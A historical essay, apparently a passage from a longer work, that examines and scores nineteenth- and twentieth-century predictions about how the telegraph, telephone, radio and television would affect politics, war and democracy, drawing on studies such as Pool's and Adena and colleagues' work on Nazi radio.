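In August 1858 a company connected Ireland and Newfoundland with a telegraph cable under the Atlantic. Queen Victoria sent President James Buchanan a greeting in which she hoped the cable would be a further link between two friendly nations. Buchanan replied that he hoped it would be "a bond of perpetual peace and friendship", and suggested that all Christian nations declare it neutral for ever, even in wartime. These were hopes and a proposal rather than predictions. New York held a parade of more than 15,000 marchers on 1 September, at about the time the cable stopped working. One of the British government's few practical uses of the cable had been to cancel orders for two regiments to sail from Canada.

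Charles Briggs and Augustus Maverick wrote in *The Story of the Telegraph* (1858), "It is impossible that old prejudices and hostilities should longer exist," because nations now had an instrument for exchanging thoughts. They assumed that nations fight because they do not understand each other. But governments that understand each other well can still go to war over a province they both want.

Some optimists in the 1850s also expected peace to come partly from Christian nations being more powerful than their enemies. Czitrom quotes a passage celebrating the telegraph for making those nations more than a match for "the hordes of barbarism", despite their smaller numbers.

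Henry David Thoreau was one of the few pessimists. In *Walden* (1854) he remarked that Americans were hurrying to build a telegraph from Maine to Texas when the two might have "nothing important to communicate", and that the first news to arrive under the Atlantic might be that Princess Adelaide had whooping cough. Traders and newspapers went on to use the telegraph heavily. Western Union, the largest American telegraph company, carried 5.9 million messages in 1867 and 40.6 million in 1883. But Thoreau was talking about the importance of messages, not their volume, and he only suggested that they might be unimportant, so his remark cannot be scored as right or wrong. Later critics took a similar view. The London *Spectator* complained that the telegraph made everyone think about everything at once, with imperfect information and too little time to reflect.

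Governments also had too little time to reflect. In July 1870 the king of Prussia, at the spa town of Ems, refused a French demand about the Spanish throne. An aide telegraphed an account of the conversation to Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian chief minister, in Berlin. Bismarck shortened it so that each side seemed to have insulted the other, and gave it to the press that evening. France declared war six days later. Bismarck and many French ministers were willing to go to war, so the telegram was not the only cause. Still, the case is awkward for Briggs and Maverick, because Bismarck made use of the rapid exchange of thoughts between nations.

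The historian David Paull Nickles studied such cases in *Under the Wire* (2003). He argues that the telegraph reduced the independence of ambassadors, whose ministers could now send them fresh instructions during a dispute, and that it compressed crises, leaving less time for tempers to cool. He compares two quarrels between Britain and the United States from before a working Atlantic cable:

- In June 1812 the United States declared war two days after a British minister announced that his government would suspend the trade restrictions that Americans most resented. The news took weeks to cross the ocean. A cable might well have prevented the war.
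- In November 1861 an American warship stopped the British steamer *Trent* and seized two Confederate envoys. The British public was furious. Letters took about two weeks each way, and by the time Washington had to answer Britain's demand, it had had time to think. It let the envoys go.

Slow communication probably helped cause a war in 1812 and prevent one in 1861. The telegraph's speed alone was therefore not enough to predict whether it would promote peace, but in 1858 nearly everyone predicted that it would.

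By July 1914 the governments of Europe had the fast communication that the optimists had wanted. Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to answer an ultimatum and then, on 28 July, declared war by ordinary telegram. The German emperor and the Russian tsar, who were cousins, exchanged friendly telegrams. After one of them, on 29 July, the tsar cancelled the general mobilisation of his army, but his ministers and generals persuaded him to order it again the next day. A week after Austria's declaration, five major powers were at war.

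It is hard to say how much the speed mattered. Alliances and the generals' railway timetables also pushed governments to act quickly, and the tsar's hesitation shows that a telegram could also cause a day's delay. But the prediction that war would become impossible failed, whichever cause mattered most. Buchanan's hope for a neutral cable failed too. On 5 August, within hours of entering the war, Britain had a ship cutting Germany's cables.

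### Who would own the wires

The predictions so far are about messages. Hardly anyone said much about the companies that would carry them.

Cave Johnson was an exception. As a congressman he had made fun of Morse's request for money. In 1846, as postmaster general, he warned that nobody could overestimate the harm the telegraph could do to the public, or the gains it could bring its owners, in the hands of private companies "not controlled by law". This was incentive analysis, since Johnson reasoned from who would own the wires and what they would gain from them. He also had an interest in the outcome, because private telegraphs would take business from the Post Office. Morse too feared a scramble by speculators and wanted the government to buy his patent, which would have made him rich, but Congress refused.

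More than fifty American telegraph companies were competing by the early 1850s, often with duplicate lines along the same routes. Western Union, formed by a merger in 1856, signed exclusive contracts with railways to run wires beside their tracks and then bought its rivals, including the last two large ones in 1866. By 1880 it had 77% of the country's telegraph line and carried 92% of its messages. These mergers aren't very surprising in hindsight, because customers would rather use one company that reaches every city than ten that each reach a few.

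In 1849 several New York dailies formed an association, later the Associated Press, to share the cost of collecting news. No paper could join without the written consent of every member, though papers elsewhere could buy the reports. By 1860 the seven members were spending more than $200,000 a year on news and getting more than half of it back from customers outside New York.

Papers in the Midwest disliked depending on the New York Associated Press and set up their own Western Associated Press in 1865. Within two years the two associations had divided the country between them, and each had signed a contract with Western Union. The telegraph company gave them cheap rates and agreed not to gather news other than market reports. In return, the associations promised to use no other company's wires and to oppose any new telegraph company. A publisher who wanted to start a rival paper now faced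 a news monopoly that a telegraph monopoly helped protect.

The men who ran these organisations had political preferences. William Henry Smith, the general agent of the Western Associated Press, helped his friend Rutherford Hayes to win the Republican presidential nomination in 1876 and advised him during the disputed election that followed. Nobody can say whether Smith's help changed the result. Johnson might have had this sort of influence in mind, although he did not say which evils he expected.

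### What Pool collected

Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and several colleagues examined predictions about it more carefully than anyone has examined those about the telegraph. They reviewed what inventors, businessmen, journalists, reformers and scholars wrote about the telephone's effects from 1876 to the Second World War, and asked which forecasts had been good and why. They published a first version in 1977 and a book, *Forecasting the Telephone*, in 1983. Their study was the first systematic check of predictions about a single medium. Pool later made his own predictions about computer networks.

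Pool sorted 186 predictions about the telephone, spread over 65 years, into four types, according to *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002), which copied his method. Some people predicted how the telephone would be used, some predicted a use and a resulting change in society, and some went directly from wide ownership to a change in society. The fourth type held everything else. Most of the predictions touched on the economics of telephone service, though few people had seriously analyzed the market.

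The study is better known for its judgement about who forecast well than for any percentage of forecasts that came true. Such a percentage would be hard to defend. Book and Frontani collected 244 early predictions about the internet but decided not to grade them, because most were worded in ways that made them impossible to measure.

Elon University lists some of the political predictions that Pool recorded. People seem to have expected a wide range of effects, including more democracy, help for grassroots organisers, movement out of the cities, world peace, better policing and more crime.

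**Equality.** Graham Rayman, in an essay on the early telephone debate, describes writers who disagreed over whether the telephone would lower class barriers or reinforce them. For a long time there were too few telephones to do much of either. Bell's companies had 5.8 million in 1910, or about one for every sixteen Americans. American farmers took to the telephone early, often by stringing their own lines, which gives some support to the writers who expected it to lower barriers. Lines reached nearly every American home only after the Second World War.

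Pool concluded that the telephone had opposing effects on the concentration of power. It let a company move its offices away from the centre, but it also let head office monitor them all day. A 1926 book excerpted in NCpedia's *Consequences of the Telephone* describes an executive on Broadway who could reach any foreman in plants across a dozen states within moments. His example could be used as evidence that the telephone centralises power, or that it lets a company locate its plants far from head office.

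**Policing.** Several writers forecast that the telephone would defeat crime. Pool and his colleagues noticed that these writers were journalists and reformers, not the telephone's developers or experts on law enforcement. The telephone proved useful to police, but also to bookmakers. In 1880 Chicago put telephone boxes on the streets, which patrolmen used to call for a wagon and their superiors used to check on them.

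According to Rayman, some people feared that the telephone would give a repressive government access to the home, while others thought it would let Americans criticise the government more freely. Both sides could later point to evidence, since governments tapped telephones and citizens used them to complain about the government.

**Diplomacy.** In 1881 *Scientific American* predicted a "kinship of humanity". John J. Carty, who became chief engineer of the telephone company AT&T, wrote that a world telephone system would someday require a common language and "join all the people of the earth into one brotherhood". Before 1914 telephone lines crossed only land and narrow seas. The telephone's best-known use in the July crisis of 1914 was a call on 1 August from Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, to the German ambassador in London, who understood him to be offering British neutrality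 if Germany left France alone. The ambassador telegraphed Berlin, and the emperor told his horrified generals to hold back in the west. That night King George V telegraphed that there had been a misunderstanding.

Politicians also used the telephone for the more ordinary task of appealing to voters. *Communications*, a chapter written in the early twentieth century, lists this among the things people already did by telephone. The sociologist Claude Fischer, whose 1992 book Rayman summarises, concluded that the telephone had not radically altered American life, and that people had used it to pursue their existing ways of life more vigorously. This outcome is close to a prediction of continuity, which few people had made, perhaps because predicting little change would not have merited a magazine article.

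### Did the good forecasters reason better?

Pool thought the best forecasts came from people who considered the technology and the market together, asking what the telephone could do, who would pay for it and how much. His leading example was Bell, who wrote from London in March 1878 to the organisers of a new telephone company. Bell pointed out that cities already had networks of gas and water pipes, and suggested that wires could join houses, shops and factories in the same way, through a central office. He thought wires would later join the offices of different cities.

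The prediction was nearly right. It was somewhat less daring than it looks now, because the first commercial telephone exchange had opened in Connecticut two months earlier. But many people who knew about the telephone in 1878 still pictured it as a way to connect two fixed points, such as a man's office and his home.

Theodore Vail's forecast of a national telephone system came true largely because he carried it out himself. He planned to join all of the Bell company's lines into one system while managing the company in its early years, but he left in 1887. *The Future of the Telephone*, an admiring account from the early twentieth century, describes how the directors brought him back in 1907 by showing him his unfinished plan. As president of AT&T, he then built the system, partly by buying competitors, and in 1909 AT&T took control of Western Union as well. Under pressure from government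 lawyers, the company agreed in 1913 to sell Western Union and to connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines. Pool recognised that Vail had fulfilled his own forecast. This makes Pool's explanation difficult to test, since the people who understood both the technology and the market were often the people who owned the company.

Some well-informed people underestimated the telephone. *Trends in Voice Communication Systems* (Butler, 1982) quotes the British Post Office's chief engineer, Mr Culley, who said in 1877 that his department had full knowledge of the telephone and that its possible use was "very limited". A year later his colleague William Preece said that Americans needed telephones because they were short of servants, while Britain had plenty of messengers and errand boys.

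Preece's reasoning took the form that Pool recommended, and it was plausible. Britain had far fewer telephones per person than the United States in 1914. But the Post Office also ran the telegraphs, which telephones threatened, and it could license and restrict the telephone companies after a court ruled in 1880 that a telephone was legally a telegraph. The pessimistic forecast came partly true, in part because the forecasters had the power to restrict telephones.

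Bell's experts made similar mistakes. In 1891 one of them, Thomas Lockwood, declared that connecting calls was too complex a task for customer-operated machinery ever to do efficiently. purple motes' *underestimating intelligence at network edges* (2010) quotes the remark as a case of a company underrating its customers. The following year, an independent company opened an automatic exchange in Indiana. The Bell companies kept most of their operators for decades, so within the Bell system Lockwood's prediction long seemed correct.

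Carty's record is the most useful one here because he made both technical and political predictions. In 1891 he called telephony without wires an interesting possibility, and in 1915 AT&T engineers working under him sent speech by radio across the Atlantic. He also predicted universal brotherhood. Knowing the technology and the market helped him to see what the company could build and sell, but it did not improve his views on war, because customers' willingness to pay for calls is not evidence about what governments will fight over.

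Pool's explanation holds up reasonably well for claims about cost and reach, with a large allowance for forecasters who could make their own predictions come true. The telephone provides few tests of it for claims about power and peace, because hardly anyone who made such claims had asked who would gain from the system. Johnson had asked this about the telegraph, and he came closer to the truth than anyone who reasoned that its speed would unite mankind. Even for cost and reach, there is some reason to doubt how much expertise helps. Book and Frontani cite a study in which secondary school pupils were as good as industry experts and academics at predicting whether a technology would succeed.

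### How the predictions score

Johnson's warning is rated "partly held up" because private control of the wires did concentrate great power, but he named no specific evils, and how much the public suffered is still debatable. Mann and Carty gave no dates, but the Civil War and the Second World War came soon enough to settle whether their predictions were right.

| Prediction | Level of claim | Way of reasoning | Mark |
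|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett, 1840s: fast news will give the masses a keener interest in public affairs | 3, who takes part and who holds power | Argument from properties | Held up |
| Bennett, 1840s, and Mann, 1852–53: shared news will make Americans one people with one feeling | 4, war and peace | Argument from properties | Failed |
| Johnson, 1846: private companies outside the law's control will gain, and the public will suffer | 3, who takes part and who holds power | Incentive analysis | Partly held up |
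| Briggs and Maverick, 1858: old hostilities between nations cannot survive the telegraph | 4, war and peace | Argument from properties | Failed |
| Bell, 1878: wires will join homes and businesses through central offices, and then join cities | 1, cost and reach | Argument by analogy | Held up |
| Carty, undated: a world telephone system will join all peoples in one brotherhood | 4, war and peace | Argument from properties | Failed |

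## Radio, from the 1910s to 1945

Until about 1920, radio was used mostly as a wireless telegraph. Ships, armies and news agencies sent messages from one point to another, and they considered it a defect that anyone with a receiver could listen in. Broadcasters built a business on the fact that anyone could listen.

In January 1920 David Sarnoff, the commercial manager of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), proposed selling families a "radio music box" for about $75. He estimated that if a million families bought one, the company would take in $75 million in three years. RCA sold roughly $83 million worth of home sets from 1922 to 1924. Like Bell with his telephone exchanges, Sarnoff had considered what people would pay for, and like Vail, he worked for a company that could help make his forecast come true.

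### What people hoped for in the 1920s

Predictions about politics were much less precise. In *Collier's* magazine in June 1922, the journalist Stanley Frost expected radio to spread understanding between the regions and make Americans a well-knit people with common ideals. Donald Mann had written nearly the same thing about the telegraph seventy years before. Other writers thought radio would shorten campaigns and end rabble-rousing, because voters at home, away from the brass bands and cheering, would have to judge the argument.

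The first big test of radio in politics was discouraging. In 1924 the Democrats let stations broadcast their convention, and listeners learned how divided the party was. After a bitter quarrel over the Ku Klux Klan, the delegates took 103 ballots to choose a candidate.

The hope that radio would inform voters held up better than the others. In 2004 the economist David Strömberg reasoned that if radio helped voters learn whom to thank for relief payments, governors would have sent more relief to places where more people had radios. He compared American counties under the main emergency relief programme of 1933 to 1935 and found that those with more listeners got more money, even after he adjusted for unemployment and other measures of need. Prosperous places bought more radios, so he also used differences in reception caused by soil and woodland, which affect how far a signal carries. Turnout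 was also higher in counties with more radios, which agrees with Wang's finding that telegraphed news raised turnout. Both results could hold without voters becoming wiser or kinder to one another.

In 1932 the German playwright Bertolt Brecht complained that radio only distributed programs, and proposed that listeners should be able to speak as well as hear. He thought the existing social order would never allow this, though a different one might. *The Psychology of Radio* (1935), by the American psychologists Cantril and Allport, mentions a similar Soviet experiment. On special occasions a citizen in Siberia could talk by microphone to a high official in Moscow while everyone else listened. This fell short of Brecht's proposal, since the state chose the occasions and presumably the citizens.

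Radio's first users talked to each other. In *Radio*, a chapter of a Nazi propaganda handbook, Hadamovsky (1933) recalled that Germany's listeners in 1923 had all been amateurs, who formed clubs to exchange technical knowledge. In 1933 he counted 100,000 amateurs and about 22 million listeners. Anyone who had judged radio by its early users would have wrongly predicted that most people would transmit as well as listen.

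### Ogburn's 150 effects

The American sociologist William Ogburn and his colleague S. Colum Gilfillan listed 150 effects of radio in *Recent Social Trends in the United States* (Mitchell, 1933), the report of a committee that President Hoover had appointed. *Innovation Without the Word* (2013) describes them as among the first academics to study technological innovation systematically, which Ogburn did by following each invention's many effects on society. The list fills six pages and has no discussion, so it doesn't show how large the effects were and gives little idea of which ones mattered.

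That made it easy to misuse. A 1933 article defending commercial broadcasting in *Education by Radio*, a bulletin for educators, cited the committee as having found 150 ways in which radio had "contributed to the progress of the nation", but the committee had only listed effects, which could be good or bad.

Most of the entries were also reports of what radio was already doing, which puts them on the edge of what counts as a prediction. Cantril and Allport sifted the list two years later and wrote up the political effects they thought well supported, adding some of their own. Several have a clear outcome:

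- Campaigns would cost more. They did. In June 1934 the two main parties still owed the big networks a total of $285,495 for airtime in the 1932 election.
- Radio would suppress barnstorming, the practice of touring the country making speeches. It did not. Harry Truman travelled some 30,000 miles by train in 1948 and won.
- Officials already in office would have a special advantage, since stations gave them time readily. This was right about Franklin Roosevelt, who went on air during the bank panic of March 1933, and it was right about Germany in a way that the list's compilers can hardly have intended.
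- Politicians would find spoken promises more binding than printed ones. Nobody has measured this, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

The entries that came true are modest and mostly about campaign practice. A list like this can hardly fail, because its authors did not have to judge which effects would outweigh others. It would have given a reader in 1933 little help in guessing whether radio would strengthen or destroy parliaments.

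### "A foe of Fascism"

Cantril and Allport argued that any device that carries messages instantly and cheaply to the remotest places, across social and political barriers, is by nature a powerful agent of democracy. They thought radio made foreign cultures seem less foreign, because it let the French listen to Italians and Germans as easily as to each other. "Inherently it is a foe of Fascism and of cultural nationalism," they wrote. They knew that dictators were using radio, but held that those dictators were "perverting the natural properties of radio".

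Like Briggs and Maverick's claim about the telegraph, this claim infers political effects purely from the technology's properties. The evidence against it was stronger, because Hitler had already been broadcasting for two years. But if every democratic use shows radio's nature and every other use is "perverting" it, nothing can count against the claim.

Their idea of democracy is also odd. They thought that a million people who hear the same jokes and arguments at the same moment will come to share tastes and attitudes. A broadcaster who wants to please the majority avoids subtlety and extreme positions, and they called this "the technique of democracy". But a dictator would also like a million people to share the same attitudes. One page after calling fascist broadcasting a perversion, they describe the Nazi "evening hour" as radio's standardising pressure "carried to its logical extreme",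 and the two descriptions are hard to reconcile. By the epilogue they are calling radio "nothing more than a highly versatile instrument of one-way communication", which is nearer the truth and implies that radio is not naturally opposed to any political system.

They were better observers than theorists. Their first chapter describes an evangelist who visited Boston and drew more people than his hall could hold, so the managers put a loudspeaker in a second hall directly below. A psychologist stood on the stairs between the two. The audiences seemed to be the same sort of people. When the evangelist asked everyone who was glad he had come to raise a hand, nearly 1,500 people did so in the upper hall and two in the lower. People upstairs gave silver and banknotes to the collection, while those downstairs gave copper and nickel. When he called for converts, most of the people downstairs went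 home, and none came forward as far as the psychologist could tell.

Cantril and Allport warned against taking the evangelist's failure to move the people downstairs as proof that a voice without a body cannot sway a crowd, as the optimists of the 1920s had hoped. The evangelist was addressing the audience he could see, and the people downstairs knew it. A speaker who addressed the microphone would speak differently, and Cantril and Allport had two examples.

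Huey Long, a senator from Louisiana, opened his broadcasts by asking listeners to telephone five friends while he chatted about nothing in particular for a few minutes. After four broadcasts he reportedly had the names of over five million people for his "Share Our Wealth" society. Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, started without a political reputation and built his following entirely by radio. He repeatedly told his audience how many millions were listening, so that each of them felt part of a large crowd. He gave them a sixteen-point platform and told them which bills to support. He claimed eight million members within months.

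Cantril and Allport's *The Psychology of Radio* (1935) contains both a theory that radio weakens demagogues and good advice for becoming one. The theory relied on the claim that people listening at home, without neighbours to infect them with enthusiasm, would be more critical than a crowd. But some 250 pages later, the book's summary of its evidence reports that people in the same room as a speaker are more alert and critical, and that radio draws more uniform responses.

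Coughlin also overestimated his own influence. In 1936 he backed William Lemke, a third-party candidate for president, and promised him nine million votes. Lemke got fewer than 900,000. Many people who enjoyed Coughlin's broadcasts voted for Roosevelt.

But Coughlin did have an effect. Wang, whose telegraph study appears in the previous section, later compared counties where hills and other terrain made Coughlin's signal stronger or weaker. Roosevelt did worse in 1936 where the signal was stronger. Those counties were also more likely to have a branch of the pro-Nazi German-American Bund, and they bought fewer war bonds during the Second World War. There was no similar test of Long's influence, because an assassin killed him in September 1935.

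### One medium in two sets of hands

The Nazis put Eugen Hadamovsky in charge of Germany's radio programmes in 1933. In his chapter that year, he rejected both sides of a dispute among German critics. Some believed that radio made people individualists because each listener supplied his own mental pictures, while others thought it must lead to collectivism. "The radio itself does not determine the effect, but rather what is transmitted," Hadamovsky wrote. The useful question was therefore what radio's owners wanted from it. He said openly that it should form a national will, and that the listener's freedom of choice ended where the unity of the nation began.

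This describes how radio works more accurately than anything in Cantril and Allport's chapter on democracy, because he was describing what he intended to do with it. Later measurements show that he got less from it than he expected.

Germany is unusually useful for measuring radio's effect on politics because the political content of its programmes changed twice, in 1929 and in January 1933. The transmitter network grew quickly over those years, but reception changed only slightly between the elections of November 1932 and March 1933, which came before and after the second change. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, counted politicians' appearances on air and found three periods. From 1926 to 1928 the rules kept politics off the radio. In 1929 the government began using radio to oppose a nationalist referendum on war reparations,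 and for the next three years ministers spoke often and the Nazis hardly at all. President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. Hitler had never been allowed on the radio before, but he spoke sixteen times in the five weeks before the election of 5 March.

The method resembles Rubin's use of distance from Mainz, described in the section on printing. Radio signals fade predictably with distance and terrain, so the economists could use each transmitter's position and power to calculate how well each of about 950 districts received it. They then tested whether the Nazi vote grew faster or slower where reception was good, adjusting for population, unemployment, religion, earlier votes and distance to the nearest large city.

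| Election | Who controlled the programmes | Nazi appearances on air | Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | Weimar government | None in the campaign | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | Hitler's government | 28 in the campaign | 43.9% | 41.0% |

Radio reduced the Nazi vote in 1930 and increased it in 1933. It had no detectable effect in 1928, when programmes were apolitical. Broadcasters had put transmitters near big cities, where the Nazis might have done badly anyway, so the estimates could simply reflect a dislike of Hitler in places with good reception. The 1928 result counts against this explanation, as does the reversal within weeks of the Nazis taking control of radio. The Nazis could still have gained more in those districts in 1933 because they had more voters left to win there. Adjustments to the estimates make this less likely but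 don't rule it out.

Assuming four voters per radio subscription, the economists also estimated that broadcasts against extremist parties persuaded about 37% of the people they could have persuaded in 1930, while Nazi broadcasts persuaded about 10% in 1933. The gap is partly because it is easier to put someone off a party than to win their support for one. The Nazis' 1933 campaign was also short and aimed at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio.

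Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, boasted in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. He was wrong about their rise to power. Their vote grew from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932, a period when they made only a handful of broadcasts and radio worked against them, and Hitler became chancellor through a bargain among politicians. Goebbels's claim is more plausible for what followed. The Nazis and their nationalist allies together won just under 52% in March 1933, so they might have lost their majority with 2.9 points less. But the police were already arresting Communist leaders by then, and a majority mattered less than it normally would.

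Over the next few years the regime used radio to encourage hatred of Jews. Where the signal was one standard deviation stronger in 1937, deportations of Jews before 1942, which often began with a neighbour's denunciation, were about 21% higher. The effect was strongest in towns with a long history of antisemitism, which the researchers measured by whether townspeople had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350. In towns that had a Jewish community then and had not attacked it, Nazi radio seems to have backfired, with fewer deportations and fewer antisemitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer*. Hadamovsky had not considered that radio's effect depended on what listeners already believed as well as on what was broadcast.

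### Who held the licence

None of the German governments that built up this control meant to give it to Hitler. In 1924 the interior minister, Karl Jarres, argued for regulating radio because he feared that uncontrolled political broadcasting would be abused to influence the masses. The state took a majority stake in the agency that supplied the news. In 1932 another interior minister, Wilhelm von Gayl, brought the regional companies under his ministry and ordered a daily "Government Hour". Six months later Hitler became chancellor and inherited this system. Jarres had seen that radio could be dangerous, but he assumed that the danger would come from outside the government.

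Britain also chose a monopoly. Licence fees funded the BBC, which carried no advertising and gave the parties equal time at general elections. Unlike German radio, it had some independence from ministers, but it was cautious, and as the only broadcaster it could exclude dissenters whether they were right or dangerous. In the early 1930s Winston Churchill, then at odds with his own party over India, complained that it kept him off the air.

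Advertising paid for broadcasting in the United States, although Herbert Hoover, as commerce secretary, had predicted in 1924 that direct advertising would be the quickest way to kill it. American stations took in $77.8 million in 1931, according to *Education by Radio*. The commercial schedule caused trouble for Hoover in the 1932 campaign, when he talked past the end of his hour into the comedian Ed Wynn's slot and sixty stations received 6,000 telephone calls of protest.

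The Radio Act of 1927 set up a commission to license stations in the "public interest, convenience and necessity". It forbade the commission to censor, and it required any station that gave or sold time to one candidate to offer the same to his rivals. The Communications Act of 1934 kept these rules and replaced the commission with the Federal Communications Commission. Before the act became law, the Senate rejected a plan to reserve a quarter of the airwaves for non-profit stations.

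Cantril and Allport describe how radio's rules and business practices limited political speech. A station could satisfy the equal-time rule by refusing airtime to every candidate, and the rule did not help candidates who could not afford to buy it. The networks let the two main parties run up debts, while Upton Sinclair, the left-wing candidate for governor of California in 1934, had to pay in advance. Licences lasted three years at most and often only six months, so stations had good reason to avoid speakers who might annoy the commission. The commission refused to renew one station's licence because of the preacher it featured, and made the Chicago Federation of Labor wait two years for permission to broadcast in the evening. Cantril and Allport concluded that radio would give little encouragement to "dissenting opinions" while vested interests controlled it.

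Coughlin's career fits this account better than it fits their theory about radio's nature. CBS dropped him in 1931, but he could buy time on independent stations because airtime was for sale and there were some 600 stations. That would have been impossible in Britain. In 1939 the broadcasters' association adopted a code against selling time to controversial speakers, and his network shrank. In 1936 no government minister could have silenced him so easily or given him every transmitter in the country.

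The same owners gave the aviator Charles Lindbergh a platform to argue against entering the war. After Pearl Harbor, according to APM Reports (2014), they willingly joined the war effort and gave valuable airtime to programmes that federal agencies produced. Frost might have recognised this unity as his "well-knit people", but the Japanese attack was mostly responsible for it.

### How the predictions score

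Frost's prediction is at the same level as Mann's about the telegraph. Mann's failed when a civil war broke out, but no such definite event tested Frost's, and nobody can say how well knit a people is. Jarres's warning "cannot be scored" because the government acted on it, so there was no uncontrolled German radio to check it against. Armies brought down the fascist governments in 1945, so their fall is not good evidence for Cantril and Allport's prediction. Radio did cross borders during the war, as the two psychologists had predicted, and the Nazis prosecuted people for listening to foreign stations. This is some evidence that radio had the property they described, but very little evidence that it had the political effect they predicted.

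| Prediction | Level of claim | Way of reasoning | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarnoff, 1920: families will buy $75 million worth of home radios in three years | 1, cost and reach | Incentive analysis | Held up |
| Frost, 1922: radio will make Americans a well-knit people | 4, war and peace | Argument from properties | Cannot be scored |
| Jarres, 1924: without state control, political broadcasters will abuse their influence over the masses | 3, who takes part and who holds power | Incentive analysis | Cannot be scored |
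| Hadamovsky, 1933: radio will form a single national will for the government that directs it | 3, who takes part and who holds power | Incentive analysis | Partly held up |
| Cantril and Allport, 1935: emotional appeals will have less effect on radio listeners than on crowds | 2, political practice | Argument from properties | Failed |
| Cantril and Allport, 1935: radio is a natural foe of fascism and presses towards universal democracy | 4, type of government | Argument from properties | Failed |

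## Television and cable, from the 1930s to the 1980s

The companies that ran American radio also built American television, so the first people to predict television's political effects had already seen radio's. One was David Sarnoff, by then president of RCA. In 1941, the year commercial television began, he wrote that candidates would have to think about their dress, smiles and gestures, because their popularity might depend on their looks as well as their words. The Second World War delayed any test of this prediction, and fewer than 20,000 sets were in use while it lasted. By 1960, 87% of American households had one, according to *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006).

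### "A better medium for truth"

Most early predictions were more optimistic than Sarnoff's. Gentzkow quotes an observer who called television "a better medium for truth" in 1951. In 1960, Sig Mickelson, the head of CBS News, expected an "infinite broadening of the democratic process", in which all Americans would understand the issues more clearly. His boss, Frank Stanton, wrote in 1962 about a "new direct and sensitive link between Washington and the people". CBS needed the goodwill of Congress, which could rewrite the rules on political broadcasts, so both men had a business reason to describe television as a public service.

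Senator John F. Kennedy gave a more careful account in *TV Guide* in November 1959, two months before he announced that he was running for president. He argued that television showed voters whether a candidate had honesty, vigour, compassion and intelligence, and that these impressions were "likely to be uncannily correct". He also argued that a "slick or bombastic orator", as *This Day In History* quotes him, was less welcome in a living room than a congenial one. Cantril and Allport had made nearly the same argument about radio in 1935, but by 1959 Huey Long and Father Coughlin had shown that it was flawed, because a skilled speaker learns to sound congenial.

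Kennedy also had an example from television itself. Harry Truman estimated that he had shaken half a million hands on his 1948 campaign tour. Four years later, according to *The Spot* (Diamond, 1992), Dwight Eisenhower sat in a New York studio and filmed answers to ordinary voters' questions for three dozen commercials. A few days later, an advertising agent found tourists queuing for a show at Radio City Music Hall and filmed them asking the questions. The campaign joined the questions to the answers and called the series "Eisenhower Answers America".

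Kennedy saw this danger too. The second half of his article warned that public relations experts might take over campaigns and tell a candidate "what to say, what to stand for and what kind of person to be" (quoted in Vice's *Why JFK Loved Television (and Hated It)*). The parties had spent $5.8 million on television in the 1956 presidential campaign, and he also worried that candidates who had to raise such sums would end up owing favours to rich donors. This analysis of incentives was better than his argument about the living room.

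Bomboy (2018), in *JFK's warnings about television, money and politics ring true today*, puts the cost of the 2016 presidential contest at about $2.65 billion, some sixteen times the inflation-adjusted total that Kennedy and Richard Nixon spent in 1960. Television contributed to the increase, but so did much longer campaigns. Congress tried to prevent what Kennedy feared by limiting broadcast spending in 1971 and setting wider limits in 1974, but the Supreme Court struck down most spending limits in 1976. Critics accused Kennedy of using, in 1960, some of the methods he had warned about, and his family's wealth made him less dependent on donors than his rivals were.

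### Party bosses on camera

In 1952 professional politicians acted as if they believed cameras would weaken party managers. The Republicans had to settle a dispute over which delegates to seat at their convention, and the managers of Senator Robert Taft, the party organisation's favourite, wanted none of the convention televised. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Politics Transformed*, Eisenhower's staff sided with the broadcasters and got cameras into the credentials hearing. Eisenhower won the dispute and then the nomination.

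Stanton's "direct" link implied the same thing on a larger scale, since people would need local party workers less if Washington could speak straight to them. The parties did lose ground, and by the 1970s a committee of social scientists argued in the SSRC's *Mass Communications and the 1976 Presidential Election* that the mass media had replaced parties as the main link between candidates and voters. *Television, Mass Polling and the Mass Media* (1997) traces the change from 1960 to 1996 and reaches much the same conclusion.

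It is hard to say how much television contributed to the decline of the party bosses. Civil service rules had begun to reduce the number of jobs they could hand out long before television. After a disastrous convention in Chicago in 1968, the Democrats wrote new rules that led most states to choose delegates in primaries, which did more than anything else to end the bosses' control of nominations. Television may have contributed to that change too, since viewers had watched the Chicago police beating demonstrators outside the convention. The new link between politicians and voters was not very direct, because journalists, pollsters and advertising consultants had replaced the party workers.

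### Did better informed citizens vote more?

The first serious check of predictions about television's political effects was "Has Television Reshaped Politics?", which Angus Campbell, a social psychologist who ran the University of Michigan's election surveys, published in the *Columbia Journalism Review* in 1962. Campbell found no rise in turnout that he could credit to television, and his surveys did not show that Americans had become more interested in politics or knew more about it. He suggested that radio had already reached the people whom newspapers missed, which left television with few new people to inform. He thought television could attract the public's attention but had not yet been shown to engage people's minds.

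The political scientist Michael Robinson (1976), in *Public Affairs Television and the Growth of Political Malaise*, cites Campbell along with a 1955 study of Iowa and a 1965 study of voting surveys, and says that all three found little or no effect on turnout. These findings showed that Mickelson's hopes were not coming true. Another forty years passed before research showed an effect in the opposite direction.

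Gentzkow noticed that television had reached different parts of the United States more than ten years apart, partly by accident. The government banned new stations during the war, and from 1948 to 1952 the Federal Communications Commission stopped issuing licences while it worked out how to keep neighbouring stations from interfering with one another. His method went roughly like this:

1. Record the year in which each of about 3,000 counties could first receive a station.
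2. Follow turnout in congressional elections in each county from 1940 to the early 1970s, and ask whether it fell, compared with other counties in the same region, once television arrived.
3. Allow for the fact that big, rich cities got stations first, by letting counties follow different paths according to their population, income and turnout in 1940.
4. Repeat the comparison among similar counties only.

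The last step works because television signals carry about 100 miles. Newton County, Indiana, had 27 people per square mile and no sizable towns, but it received television early because it was near Chicago, while other equally rural counties got it later. A social change that began in the big cities should not have reached Newton County at the same time as Chicago's television signals.

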